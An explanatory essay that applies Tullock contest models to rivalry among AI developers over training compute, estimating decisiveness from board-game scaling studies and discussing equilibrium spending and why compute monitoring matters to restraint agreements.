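# Contest models of the competition for AI training compute, and what they imply for monitoring

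## What a contest is, and what AI developers compete for

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals spend money or effort they cannot get back, and each rival's chance of winning a prize depends on how much it spends relative to the others. Economists have used the idea to study patent races, lawsuits, election campaigns and wars. It also applies when developers of large AI models decide how much computing to pay for to train each new model.

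Suppose two developers, A and B, sell to the same customers, and each must set its training budget before it knows how good the other's model will be. The better model wins a market worth $100 billion (the figures are invented), and each developer's chance of having the better model equals its share of their combined spending. If both spend $20 billion, each has an even chance of winning. That chance is worth $50 billion, so each has an expected gain of $30 billion after paying for its training run. If B instead spends $60 billion, A's training run still produces the same model, but A's chance of winning falls to a quarter and its expected gain falls by $25 billion, to $5 billion. Each developer's managers know the other could raise its budget in this way when they set their own.

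### The parts of the model

The players are A and B. A player's effort, written x, is what it spends to improve its chance of winning. The prize, written V, is what the winner gains over the loser. The prize may be profit or market share for a firm, and perhaps strategic control for a state. Effort is a sunk cost, meaning that the player cannot recover it whether it wins or loses. Konrad's *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests* treats this as the feature that marketing, litigation, patent races and military combat have in common. AI training fits this description reasonably well. The chips' owner can reuse them after a training run, but cannot recover the electricity or the months of chip time spent on it.

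The rule that turns everyone's efforts into each player's chance is the contest success function. In the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* it is a function that rises with a player's own effort and falls with anyone else's, and in most applications the chances add up to one. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock:

p_i = x_i^r / (x_1^r + x_2^r + … + x_n^r)

Here p_i is player i's chance of winning, n is the number of players, and the exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a lead in effort raises the chance of winning. If A spends 20 and B spends 10, A's chance is 20/30, or two thirds, when r = 1, and 400/500, or 80 percent, when r = 2. When r = 0, effort makes no difference. In the limit as r grows, A is certain to win, and economists call this case an all-pay auction. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues,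 2024) defines a player's payoff as its chance times the prize, minus its effort, and assumes equal chances if nobody spends anything. The opening scene used the same payoff with r = 1.

The number p_i can also be read as player i's share of a divisible prize, such as a market. A player with a p_i of two thirds then gets two thirds of the customers, rather than a two-in-three chance of getting them all. According to *An Introduction to Contests*, the choice of reading seldom changes how players behave. The exceptions it mentions arise mainly in contests with several rounds, where a player can go bankrupt along the way. These exceptions may matter for AI, since a developer that depends on investors' money can run out of it after losing early rounds.

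To predict what the players will spend, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of efforts from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Corchón adopts it in *The theory of contests* as the least disputed equilibrium concept for such games. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The basic model also assumes that all players choose at the same time, which is a simplification because developers build over several years and can see some of each other's construction sites.

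### How a contest differs from an auction and from a market

A collector who bids 10 for a painting in an ordinary auction and is outbid keeps the 10, whereas a losing player in a contest forfeits it and has to allow for that possibility when deciding how much to put in. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2025) show in *Tullock Contests in the Wild* that when chances of winning are also proportional to effort, each further unit of effort adds less to a player's chance than the one before. As a result, two or more parties stay in at equilibrium, and the most efficient of them does not always win.

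In an ordinary market, a film studio that buys computers may push up the price for a weather service, but the service still gets the same forecasts from its machines. A's purchases, by contrast, make B's machines less useful, and B's do the same to A's. Corchón distinguishes markets, where people trade things whose ownership is settled, from contests, where they fight over who will own them. AI developers do both. They buy chips by voluntary exchange, like any customer, but they want many of those chips in order to take something that a rival also wants.

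The model began as a way to measure waste. In 1967 Tullock argued that economists had underestimated the harm done by monopolies because they had left out what firms spend to obtain one. *An Introduction to Contests* lists examples of such spending, including bribery, pressure for favourable laws, and patent litigation such as the 600 lawsuits that Alexander Graham Bell faced over the telephone. In 1974 Anne Krueger, writing about producers who push for protection from foreign competitors, called this spending rent-seeking, meaning effort that goes into capturing a gain instead of creating one. Tullock's 1980 essay, *Efficient Rent Seeking*, supplied the formula with the exponent, which let others describe lobbying, research races and military spending with the same few symbols, changing only what counts as effort and what counts as the prize.

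The original conclusion that contest spending is waste applies less easily to AI training. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing of value to society, which a planner would stop, from contests such as research races, which the planner might want to subsidise. Training a model belongs at least partly with research, because customers get a better model. Money that A spends only to stay ahead of B is closer to spending on Tullock's lawsuits. No developer's accounts separate the two kinds of spending, so it is an assumption to treat all spending on AI training as waste.

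### Chips, training and who the rivals are

Effort in this contest takes physical form in accelerators ("chips" for short), which are built for the arithmetic of AI models. Examples are GPUs (graphics processing units, first designed for drawing images) and Google's TPUs. Training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and training compute is the computation that goes into developing models. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary additions and multiplications that chips carry out. Inference is the computation that serves users once the model exists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. Training often takes thousands of chips working together in one large data center. The paper also lists data, algorithms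 and skilled people as inputs, and a better algorithm can achieve the same capability with less compute, so FLOP is an incomplete measure of what a developer puts in.

Developers can use the same chips to serve customers or to do research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of rival AI laboratories, Gan (2026) assumes that each laboratory divides its compute between serving customers, research into stronger models, and safety research, so compute used for one is unavailable for the others. The number of chips a developer has therefore limits how much effort it can put into the contest, but doesn't show how much it is putting in. A firm with a very large stock of chips may be using most of them to serve customers.

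Few firms can afford to compete at this level. Gan's baseline has three laboratories. The signatories of the voluntary safety accord that the White House drew up in September 2026 were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Governments back the firms, above all those of the United States and China. Sastry and colleagues note that governments already pay for chip production at home, subsidise access to compute, and restrict sales of chips to competing countries. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms and suggest that their results might carry over to competition between the two countries. That extension needs some care, because a firm's prize and costs are both measured in money, while a state may care about security in ways that are hard to weigh against a budget.

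### Competing with compute and competing for compute

AI developers are in two contests at once, which are easy to confuse. They compete *with* compute when they use it to train models that will win customers, or control. The effort in this contest is training compute, and the prize is the market. Developers also compete *for* compute when they try to get a limited supply of chips, along with the sites and electricity to run them. Here the effort is money, and the prize is the chips.

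In April 2026, OpenAI made a claim about the first contest when it told investors that its early build-up of computing gave it a key advantage over Anthropic (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic*, 2026). Its memo estimated that the data centers available in 2025 could draw 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power for OpenAI and 1.4 for Anthropic (Quartz, 2026). Put into Tullock's formula with r = 1 and no other players, those figures would give OpenAI a 58 percent chance of winning. That number is unreliable because the capacity covers inference as well as training, the figure for Anthropic is a competitor's guess, and OpenAI was seeking money from the investors it addressed.

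The second contest is visible in purchase agreements. *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute* describes a deal in which Anthropic buys GPUs from the chip maker AMD and AMD invests in Anthropic. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic was considering designing its own chips so that it would depend less on Google and Amazon. Google competes with Anthropic for customers and also supplies it with compute.

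The same formula can describe both the contest for customers and the contest for chips. Garimidi and colleagues point out that a Tullock contest with r = 1 is equivalent to dividing a fixed quantity of a good among buyers at a common price. If A offers 20 and B offers 10 for a supply of 3,000 chips, A gets 2,000, B gets 1,000, and both pay the same price per chip. If both then double their offers, the price doubles but each gets the same number of chips as before. Neither side gains anything in the contest for customers, and the chip sellers take in twice as much. When the supply is fixed, each extra chip A buys also leaves B with one fewer. How far supply is fixed, and what rules might divide it, are separate questions from who wins the customers.

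Garimidi and colleagues also work through the example of Bitcoin mining. Miners run computers in a race to add the next block of transactions, and each miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. The formula with r = 1 holds there because the protocol is built that way. No protocol determines which AI developer wins, so applying the formula to them is an assumption that needs justification.

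### Why monitoring enters

Now A and B each choose between a budget of 10 and a budget of 20, with the prize still at 100 and r = 1. The table gives their expected gains after costs, rounded, with A's first.

| | B spends 10 | B spends 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A spends 10 | 40, 40 | 23, 47 |
| A spends 20 | 47, 23 | 30, 30 |

Whatever B does, A is better off spending 20, and the same holds for B. Both therefore spend 20, which is the Nash equilibrium, and each ends with 30. If both spent 10, their chances would be unchanged, but each would end with 40. Both would therefore welcome an agreement to spend 10, but neither wants to spend 10 while the other spends 20, because its gain would fall to 23.

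In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival firms soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh point out that each firm may be reluctant to slow down because it thinks a rival would press ahead. In Gan's model, when one laboratory adopts the slower pace that would suit them all, the others slow only part of the way to that pace, and risk falls by much less than it would under a rule binding everyone.

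The motive for restraint in these two models differs from the one in the table. A and B want to save money, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh have no direct development costs and fear a disaster that would end everyone's profits. The danger grows as the most advanced AI model moves further ahead of safety research. This fear can partly replace an agreement, because when the danger is high enough, unrestrained racing is no longer an equilibrium and self-interested firms can hold back without a government forcing them to. In the basic version of the model, each firm can see the other's progress. If firms can instead hide new capabilities until deployment, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

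Any agreement to hold back therefore depends on what the parties can find out about each other, and compute is a natural thing to monitor. Sastry and colleagues argue that large data centers full of specialised chips can be detected and computing power can be measured, whereas algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to control. How soon a party detects a breach matters as much as whether it can detect one. Suppose A and B have agreed on 10 each and A secretly goes to 20. If B finds out while it can still raise its own budget to 20, A ends with 30, which is worse than the 40 it had by keeping its word. If B finds out only when A's model is on sale, A keeps the 47.

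## How training compute becomes a chance of winning

There are reasons to expect Tullock's formula, or something close to it, to describe who wins in the market for AI models. The formula follows if developers search at random for ideas and the best idea wins, or if customers choose between models whose quality rises with the logarithm of compute. Programs trained to play board games also beat one another at rates that fit the formula, so researchers can measure r, at least for those games.

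### The best of many ideas

Suppose each billion dollars of compute lets a developer test one idea for a better model. Nobody can tell in advance which ideas are good, and the developer with the best one wins. Developer A tests 20 ideas and developer B tests 10. Each of the 30 is equally likely to be the best, so A wins with probability 20/30. This is Tullock's formula with r = 1. The result holds whether a few ideas are brilliant and most are mediocre, or all are about equally good, as long as both developers draw from the same pool and exact ties are rare.

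*The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) proved the result for firms that each choose how many research trials to pay for. It extended earlier work in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1999). The survey *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya) explains that the prize in this tournament differs slightly from the fixed V of the basic model, because the best of 60 ideas tends to be worth more than the best of 30. Baye and Hoppe also studied patent races, where the first firm to finish wins. If a firm's chance of finishing at any moment rises with its effort to the power r, and r is at most 1, the race is equivalent to a Tullock contest with exponent r. This equivalence holds only if the prize is not too large and the firms hardly discount the future.

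An r below 1 is plausible for a large AI developer, since a second team often repeats part of what the first one tried. If a developer doubles its compute and gets only 1.5 times as many distinct ideas, r is about 0.58.

### Customers who choose between models

Now suppose that each customer compares the quality of A's and B's models, adds something personal to each, such as habit or fit with existing software, and takes the model with the higher total. Econometricians usually assume that the personal part follows what they call an extreme-value distribution. A's market share is then

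share of A = e^(q_A) / (e^(q_A) + e^(q_B))

where q is quality, measured on a scale set by how much customers' tastes differ. This is the logit rule. If quality is a times the natural logarithm of compute, then e^q equals x^a, and A's share becomes x_A^a / (x_A^a + x_B^a). That is a Tullock share with r = a.

In this derivation, r is high when customers notice the quality that extra compute adds and will switch suppliers to get it, and low when they stay with the supplier they already use. With a = 0.5, a developer with twice its rival's compute gets 59 percent of the market. This assumes equal prices, but the developer with the weaker model can charge less.

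Jia and colleagues describe a more general version in which each player's performance is its effort multiplied by luck, and a higher r means luck matters less. With more than two players, this model yields Tullock's exact formula only if luck follows one particular distribution. For real markets, the formula is better seen as an approximation.

### Ratings from board games

Elo ratings predict chess results from the difference between two players' ratings. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten points for every one conceded. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, set out what follows if ratings depend on compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds s points, and the players use compute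 x_A and x_B, A's expected score becomes x_A^(s/400) / (x_A^(s/400) + x_B^(s/400)), so the exponent r is s/400.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the cleanest measurement of s. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The models learned through AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network improves only by playing against itself. Jones varied network size, training length and board size, from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training. He then played the snapshots against each other, with 1,024 matches per pairing, calculated their Elo ratings, and took the best rating at each level of compute.

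Between random play and perfect play, ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which gives r = 500/400 = 1.25. A player with twice its opponent's compute then wins with probability 2^1.25 / (2^1.25 + 1), or about 70 percent. Jones puts the figure at roughly two thirds and notes that this closely resembles a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. This toy model is the contest of ideas described above, and a win rate of exactly two thirds would mean r = 1 and a slope of 400 points. His fitted slope is steeper, so the match is only approximate, and he claims no more than a happy coincidence.

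Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. In both games r was 0.55, less than half the value for Hex. They could not explain the difference. It may come from the games, or it may arise because Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider.

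| | r | Expected score with 2 times the compute | Expected score with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |
| Best of many random draws | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Hex (Jones) | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |

These values hold only while there is room to improve. Once a program plays perfectly, more compute doesn't help, and two developers with perfect programs have equal chances however much compute they use. Perfect play may take far more compute to reach. In Hex, each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

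Jones also found that compute spent while playing can substitute for training compute. A Hex program trained with ten times as much compute needed about fifteen times less compute to choose its moves at the same strength. A developer with fewer chips for training can therefore partly make up the difference by letting its model compute for longer on each task, and an x that counts only training compute will understate that developer's effort.

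Extra spending can even be wasted. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros report that larger networks for checkers and the board game Oware improved up to a point and then got worse, because they learned common late-game positions better at the expense of more important early-game ones. Network size caused the decline, and a developer that notices it can go back to the smaller network.

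### Ratios or differences

Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio of efforts, so 20 against 10 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives the formula from a set of assumptions. A player's chance of winning must rise with its own effort and fall with the others', and players who make equal efforts must have equal chances. The key assumption is that the outcome between any two players depends only on their own efforts, not on a third player's. Together, these conditions give a rule that assigns each player a score based on its effort and makes its chance of winning equal to its share of the total score. The score for effort x takes the form x^r if multiplying everybody's effort by the same number leaves all the chances unchanged, which *New contest success functions* (2014) calls scale invariance.

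Some of these assumptions fit AI developers badly. Suppose A has 20, B has 10, and a third developer, C, enters with 10. With r = 1 the shares become a half, a quarter and a quarter, so A's share is still twice B's. But if C's model is a near copy of B's, C will probably take its customers mostly from B, and A will keep close to its original two thirds. Developers with equal compute may also have unequal chances, because one developer's model may already be widely used in offices. Economists handle that case by giving each player's score its own weight.

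The main alternative makes the difference in effort count. Jia and colleagues credit Jack Hirshleifer (1989) with the comparison between the two forms. In the logit version of the difference form, A's chance is

p_A = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x_A − x_B)))

where k is a constant that plays the part of r. Skaperdas derived this form as well. It replaces scale invariance with the assumption that adding the same amount to everybody's effort changes nothing. With k = 0.1, a lead of 20 to 10 gives A a 73 percent chance, and so does a lead of 110 to 100. The ratio form with r = 1 gives 67 percent and 52 percent.

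The Hex results fit the ratio form better than the difference form. Under the difference form, with compute as the effort, each additional unit of compute would have added the same number of rating points. Instead, ratings rose with the logarithm of compute over several orders of magnitude. The ratio form goes wrong at one extreme, because it gives a player that uses no compute no chance against one that uses any, whereas a developer that sits out a round of training still has some chance because it can sell last year's model.

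Sorokin and Matros (2026) prove in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* that under Tullock's formula, for every value of r, more effort by the player in front reduces what the player behind gains from its next unit. If r = 1 and B spends 10, one more unit raises B's chance of winning by 2.2 percentage points when A spends 20, but only 1.6 points when A spends 40. The effect may run the other way where followers can learn a good deal from a leader's research, and Tullock's formula cannot represent that kind of rivalry.

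### Effective compute

A developer can also raise its chance of winning by using more efficient algorithms. The natural x in the formula is therefore effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If A's algorithms need half as much computation as B's to reach the same performance, but B has twice as much training compute, their chances are equal.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that each year better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 and better hardware multiplies the computation a dollar buys by 1.4. A developer with a constant budget would then have nearly four times as much effective compute each year as the year before. If its rivals get the same improvements, however, the common factor cancels out of Tullock's formula and nobody's odds change. An improvement that one developer keeps secret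 changes the odds, just as extra chips would.

Shared algorithmic progress doesn't fully cancel out if new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites recent evidence that much algorithmic progress is of this kind. Suppose effective compute grows as training compute to the power 1.2. An r of 1 for effective compute is then an r of 1.2 for training compute, so a discovery that everyone shares raises the chance of winning for the developer with more training compute.

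### Whether a lead in compute goes on mattering

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that shared progress eventually brings the smaller developer level with the larger one. Their answer differs from that of Tullock's formula because they measure a model by its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next piece of text. Loss falls toward a floor as effective compute, C, grows. Using published estimates, they write loss as 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7.

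They then compare a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year (its models are the "meek" ones of the title) with one that starts from the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 annually. By their formula, the richer developer's advantage in loss grows for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero because both developers' models approach the same minimum loss. The evidence from real models is mixed. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, the best model available at a fixed low price has been catching up with the best model at any price. But when the authors compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or even growing.

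A small gap in loss can still decide a contest. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take opportunities before the others. Gundlach and colleagues accept that differences in loss may be a poor guide to relative performance in competitive settings.

Fogelson and colleagues, who include the earlier paper's three authors, worked out when the gap closes in general. They again compare two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates, and ask how the gap between them on a measure of performance changes. If the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, the gap always closes in the long run. If it has no limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which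 rises by only a constant each time compute is squared. Many measures without a limit grow faster than this, including playing strength in games and the length of the tasks a model can complete, and on those the developer whose compute grows faster keeps its lead.

Two AI models can converge on one measure of quality but not on another. Suppose A's model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and B's 80 percent, and a few years later they answer 99 and 98 percent correctly. The gap in scores has fallen from ten points to one, but B's model makes twice as many errors as A's in both years. Under the logit rule, A's market share falls from 73 percent to 52 if ten points of score are worth one unit of quality to customers, but stays at 73 percent if halving the errors is worth one unit.

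This example also gives a value for r, though its customers are invented. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's errors takes about 90 times as much training compute. If customers count each halving as one unit of quality, r is about 0.22, and a developer with twice its rival's compute gets only 54 percent of the market. The value of r would be larger if customers cared more about errors or differed less in their tastes.

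Decisiveness therefore depends on what customers or governments value. A firm that needs software to sort invoices may eventually find every model good enough, and extra compute will then win none of its business. Fogelson and colleagues compare this to chess, where a cheap phone can now beat the world champion. The comparison works because the champion stays about as strong as before. Being good enough to beat a human does not help when the opponent is another developer's latest model.

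The other extreme is a government contract that goes to whichever model ranks first. The best-funded developer could win it every time, even with a lead too small to notice, so the contest is close to an all-pay auction. Fogelson and colleagues note that their classification does not cover such prizes, since the reward depends on several players' performance at once. Where luck affects the ranking, they suggest using win rates or Elo ratings, which again give Tullock's formula.

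### How large r is for language models

None of the measured values of r comes from a language model. Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 operations on a single graphics card, far fewer than a commercial model uses, and every game of Hex has a clear winner. Fogelson and colleagues don't estimate r for language models, but they report two findings about how capability grows with compute. Ho and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmark scores into one capability index and found that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The customer-choice derivation requires this relationship, but calculating r would also require knowing how many customers change supplier for each point on the index. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) found that the length of tasks a model can complete grows as a power of training compute, although they inferred some of their data from benchmark scores.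 If customers divided their spending in proportion to task length, the exponent in that relationship would be r.

A direct estimate of r would compare developers' market shares with their training compute. The data are poor because the largest developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model. Even with good data, cause and effect would be hard to separate, a problem Jia and colleagues raise for contests in general. A developer that investors expect to win can raise more money and buy more chips, so compute and market share would rise together even if r were low.

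For now, it is sensible to try several values of r. According to OpenAI's memo to investors, its capacity was just over a third larger than Anthropic's, which gives it a 54 percent chance of winning with the r of Connect Four and 59 percent with the r of Hex. Over that range, the choice of r hardly matters for a lead this size. It would matter if nearly all customers agreed on which model was best and bought only that one, because r could then be much higher. With r = 5, the same lead gives OpenAI an 82 percent chance.

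## How much rivals spend in equilibrium

Once r is known, Tullock's formula gives A's and B's odds for any two budgets, but it doesn't show which budgets they will choose. In the opening section's table they could choose only 10 or 20. If they can choose any amount, each gains by spending more as long as another dollar adds more than a dollar to its expected winnings. In equilibrium, the last dollar each rival spends adds exactly one dollar to its expected winnings.

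The examples below use a prize of $1,000 billion, an invented round number. Amounts are in billions of dollars unless stated otherwise.

### Equal rivals

When two developers, A and B, compete for a prize of 1,000 with r = 1, each spends 250 in equilibrium. If both spent 200, one more dollar from A would add $1.25 to its expected winnings, so A should spend more. If both spent 300, A's last dollar would add only 83 cents, so A should spend less. At 250 each, neither can gain by changing its spending. Each has an even chance of winning, worth 500, and expects to keep 250 after costs.

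The general result comes from player i's payoff:

payoff_i = V × x_i^r / S − x_i, where S = x_1^r + … + x_n^r

The payoff is highest where a small increase in x_i brings in exactly what it costs. Differentiating with respect to x_i gives

r × V × x_i^(r−1) × (S − x_i^r) / S² = 1

The left side is the gain from one more dollar of effort, and the right side is the dollar. If all n rivals spend the same amount x, then S = n × x^r, and most of the terms cancel:

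r × V × (n − 1) / (n² × x) = 1

Each rival therefore spends x = rV(n−1)/n², and together they spend rV(n−1)/n. Dissipation, the economic term for total spending as a share of the prize, is r(n−1)/n. Garimidi and colleagues report that when r = 1, there is only one equilibrium in which every player picks a definite amount.

The table applies the formula to r = 1 and to the two values measured in board games.

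| r | Each of two rivals spends | and expects to keep | Each of five rivals spends | and expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 138 | 363 | 88 | 112 |
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 160 | 40 |
| 1.25 | 313 | 188 | 200 | 0 |

With more rivals, each spends less because its chance of winning is smaller, but total spending rises. When r = 1, two developers together spend half the prize's value, and five spend 80 percent of it. When r = 1.25, five developers together spend the prize's full value, so each expects to gain nothing.

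Here, n is the number of independent decision-makers. Garimidi and colleagues point out that with r = 1 no player gains by entering under several names, so a company that splits its research between two laboratories still counts as one rival.

The formula may also explain why few firms enter. With r = 1, each of n equal rivals expects to keep V/n², which is 63 with four rivals and 40 with five. If a developer must pay 50 to build a team and a first data center before it can compete, four developers can each cover that cost, but a fifth would lose money by entering.

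### When one rival pays more for compute

Now suppose A pays 1 for each unit of compute and B pays 2, perhaps because export controls keep B from buying the best chips. Let x be the number of units a developer buys and c its cost per unit. With r = 1, the equilibrium conditions are

V × x_B / (x_A + x_B)² = c_A

V × x_A / (x_A + x_B)² = c_B

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x_A / x_B = c_B / c_A, so A's chance of winning is c_B / (c_A + c_B), which is two thirds here. Multiplying the first equation by x_A and the second by x_B makes their left sides identical, so c_A × x_A = c_B × x_B. Both developers therefore spend the same amount of money, V × c_A × c_B / (c_A + c_B)². Here they spend 222 each, or 444 in total, compared with 500 when their costs are equal. A gets 222 units of compute and B gets 111. After subtracting what they spend, the expected gain is 444 for A and 111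 for B.

B's higher cost reduces A's spending too. Suppose both start at 250 units, and then B's cost doubles. B's best reply to A's 250 units is to buy only 104, and A's best reply to 104 is 218. B then buys slightly more, and after a few adjustments they settle at 222 for A and 111 for B. Economists call this the discouragement effect. The weaker player cuts back because extra effort is unlikely to be worth the cost, and the stronger player can then do less. If B's cost is four times A's, total spending falls to 320.

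With more than two developers, a high-cost rival may leave altogether. Garimidi and colleagues present a result by Arnosti and Weinberg, who studied Bitcoin miners with different electricity and hardware costs. There is a threshold cost, c*, above which nobody takes part. It equals the sum of the active players' unit costs divided by one less than their number. An active player's chance of winning is

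p_i = 1 − c_i / c*

and it buys (V / c*) × p_i units of compute. (The formula that Garimidi and colleagues print for these purchases doesn't reproduce the chances; this one follows from the equilibrium conditions.)

Suppose A and B both have a unit cost of 1, and a third developer, C, is deciding whether to compete. With only A and B active, c* is (1 + 1) / 1 = 2, so C enters only if its unit cost is below 2. The table shows what happens as C's cost approaches 2.

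| C's unit cost | C's chance | C spends | Total spending | A and B each expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 222 | 667 | 111 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 122 | 612 | 184 |
| 2 | 0% | 0 | 500 | 250 |

A developer with a unit cost of 2 wins a third of the time against one rival with a unit cost of 1, but adding a second such rival puts it exactly at the point of leaving. Whether C competes therefore depends on the number of efficient competitors as well as on its own costs.

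Modest differences in cost can make rivals' chances of winning very unequal. Garimidi and colleagues give an example in which miners have unit costs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1. Only the seven miners with the lowest costs take part, no matter how many others there are. The miner with the lowest costs wins 43 percent of the time, while the seventh, whose costs are 75 percent higher, wins less than 1 percent of the time.

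### When a small lead decides everything

The symmetric formula no longer gives an equilibrium when r is too high. With r = 1.5 and five rivals, each would spend 240 under the formula for a chance worth only 200, so each would do better by spending nothing. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, place the limit at r = n/(n−1), which is 1.25 for five rivals and 2 for two.

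Above the limit, some rivals may stay out. With r = 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which three of the five developers spend 333 each and break even, while the other two spend nothing. The model doesn't determine which three compete. If the developers also differ in efficiency, it can be difficult to find out whether such an equilibrium exists. He and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete when many players have an r between 1 and 2, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A computer can still check the case of a handful of AI developers.

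With two equal rivals and r above 2, no pair of non-random budgets is an equilibrium. If both spend what the first-order condition requires, both lose money, so either would rather drop out. If one drops out, the other can cut its spending to almost nothing, which gives the first a reason to return.

In an all-pay auction, by contrast, the higher effort always wins. If B's managers could predict that A would spend 400, they would spend slightly more and win. A would respond by spending slightly more again. Because a rival can outspend a predictable budget, each must choose its budget at random, which economists call a mixed strategy.

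A will randomize between different amounts only if they all give it the same expected payoff. If A spends x, that payoff is V × F(x) − x, where F(x) is the probability that B spends less than x. Spending nothing gives zero, so the other amounts must too, and F(x) = x / V. B is therefore equally likely to choose any amount between 0 and 1,000, and so is A. Each spends 500 on average, so their combined spending averages the full value of the prize. Hillman and Riley worked out the two-player auction in 1989.

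*The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that rivals can spend the whole prize, on average, even when a contest falls short of this extreme. When r is above 2 and players can choose any amount, there is a symmetric equilibrium in mixed strategies in which average total spending equals the prize. For two equal developers, total spending rises from 500 at r = 1 to 1,000 at r = 2, and its average stays at 1,000 for higher r. Average total spending never exceeds the prize in equilibrium, because a player that expected to lose money could spend nothing.

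In any single contest, however, total spending may well exceed the prize. Baye and colleagues calculate that this happens half the time in an all-pay auction between two equal players, and 44 percent of the time when there are very many players. If an observer saw two developers spend a combined 1,300 on a prize of 1,000, that would not by itself show that either had made a mistake.

A contest with more than two rivals can have many equilibria. In the symmetric equilibrium with five developers, each spends 200 on average but less than 63 half the time, because it would have to outspend four others to win. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, found infinitely many other equilibria in which equal rivals behave differently from one another. If rivals value the prize differently, total spending can also depend on which equilibrium they reach.

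### Unequal rivals in an all-pay auction

Suppose the prize is worth V1 = 1,000 to A and V2 = 500 to B. B will never spend more than 500, so A can guarantee a win by spending 500 and keep the other 500. In equilibrium, A picks an amount at random between 0 and 500. B spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks from the same range. Average total spending is

(V2 / 2) × (1 + V2 / V1) = 375

compared with 1,000 between equals. A spends 250 on average and B spends 125. A expects to gain 500 and B expects to gain nothing. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* states the general rule for a single prize: if one player values it strictly more than everyone else does, only that player has a positive expected payoff.

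A cost disadvantage has much the same effect. Garimidi and colleagues show that a player whose effort costs twice as much chooses the same effort as one who values the prize half as much. A developer that pays double for compute therefore buys 125 units on average, as B did, but pays 250 for them. Total compute falls to 375 units and total spending to 500.

The next table compares this contest with the r = 1 contest, using a unit cost of 1 for the leader.

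| Follower's unit cost | Total spending, r = 1 | Follower's chance, r = 1 | Total spending, all-pay auction | Follower's chance, all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 444 | 33% | 500 | 25% |
| 4 | 320 | 20% | 250 | 13% |

Greater decisiveness doubles total spending when rivals are equal but can reduce it when they are unequal. Total spending is the same in the two contests when the follower pays about 2.4 times as much as the leader for compute. Beyond that ratio, rivals spend less in the all-pay auction, because the follower often gives up and the leader can win with less. Spending in a very decisive AI contest would therefore be highest when the leading developers are closely matched.

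### What people do in the laboratory

Economists can't easily test these predictions on real firms, whose efforts and costs are mostly confidential. Instead, they pay volunteers to play contests for small sums. Millner and Pratt ran the first laboratory test of a Tullock contest in 1989. They paired subjects, changed the pairs each round, and let each subject spend money on a chance to win $8. With r = 1, each subject spends $2 in equilibrium. The actual subjects spent significantly more on average, and the amounts differed widely even though all the subjects were in the same position.

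Many later experiments found the same result. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of contests with r = 1 and equal players. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess ranged from 10 to 256 percent across those 28 studies. In some studies, subjects lost money on average, which they could have avoided by spending nothing.

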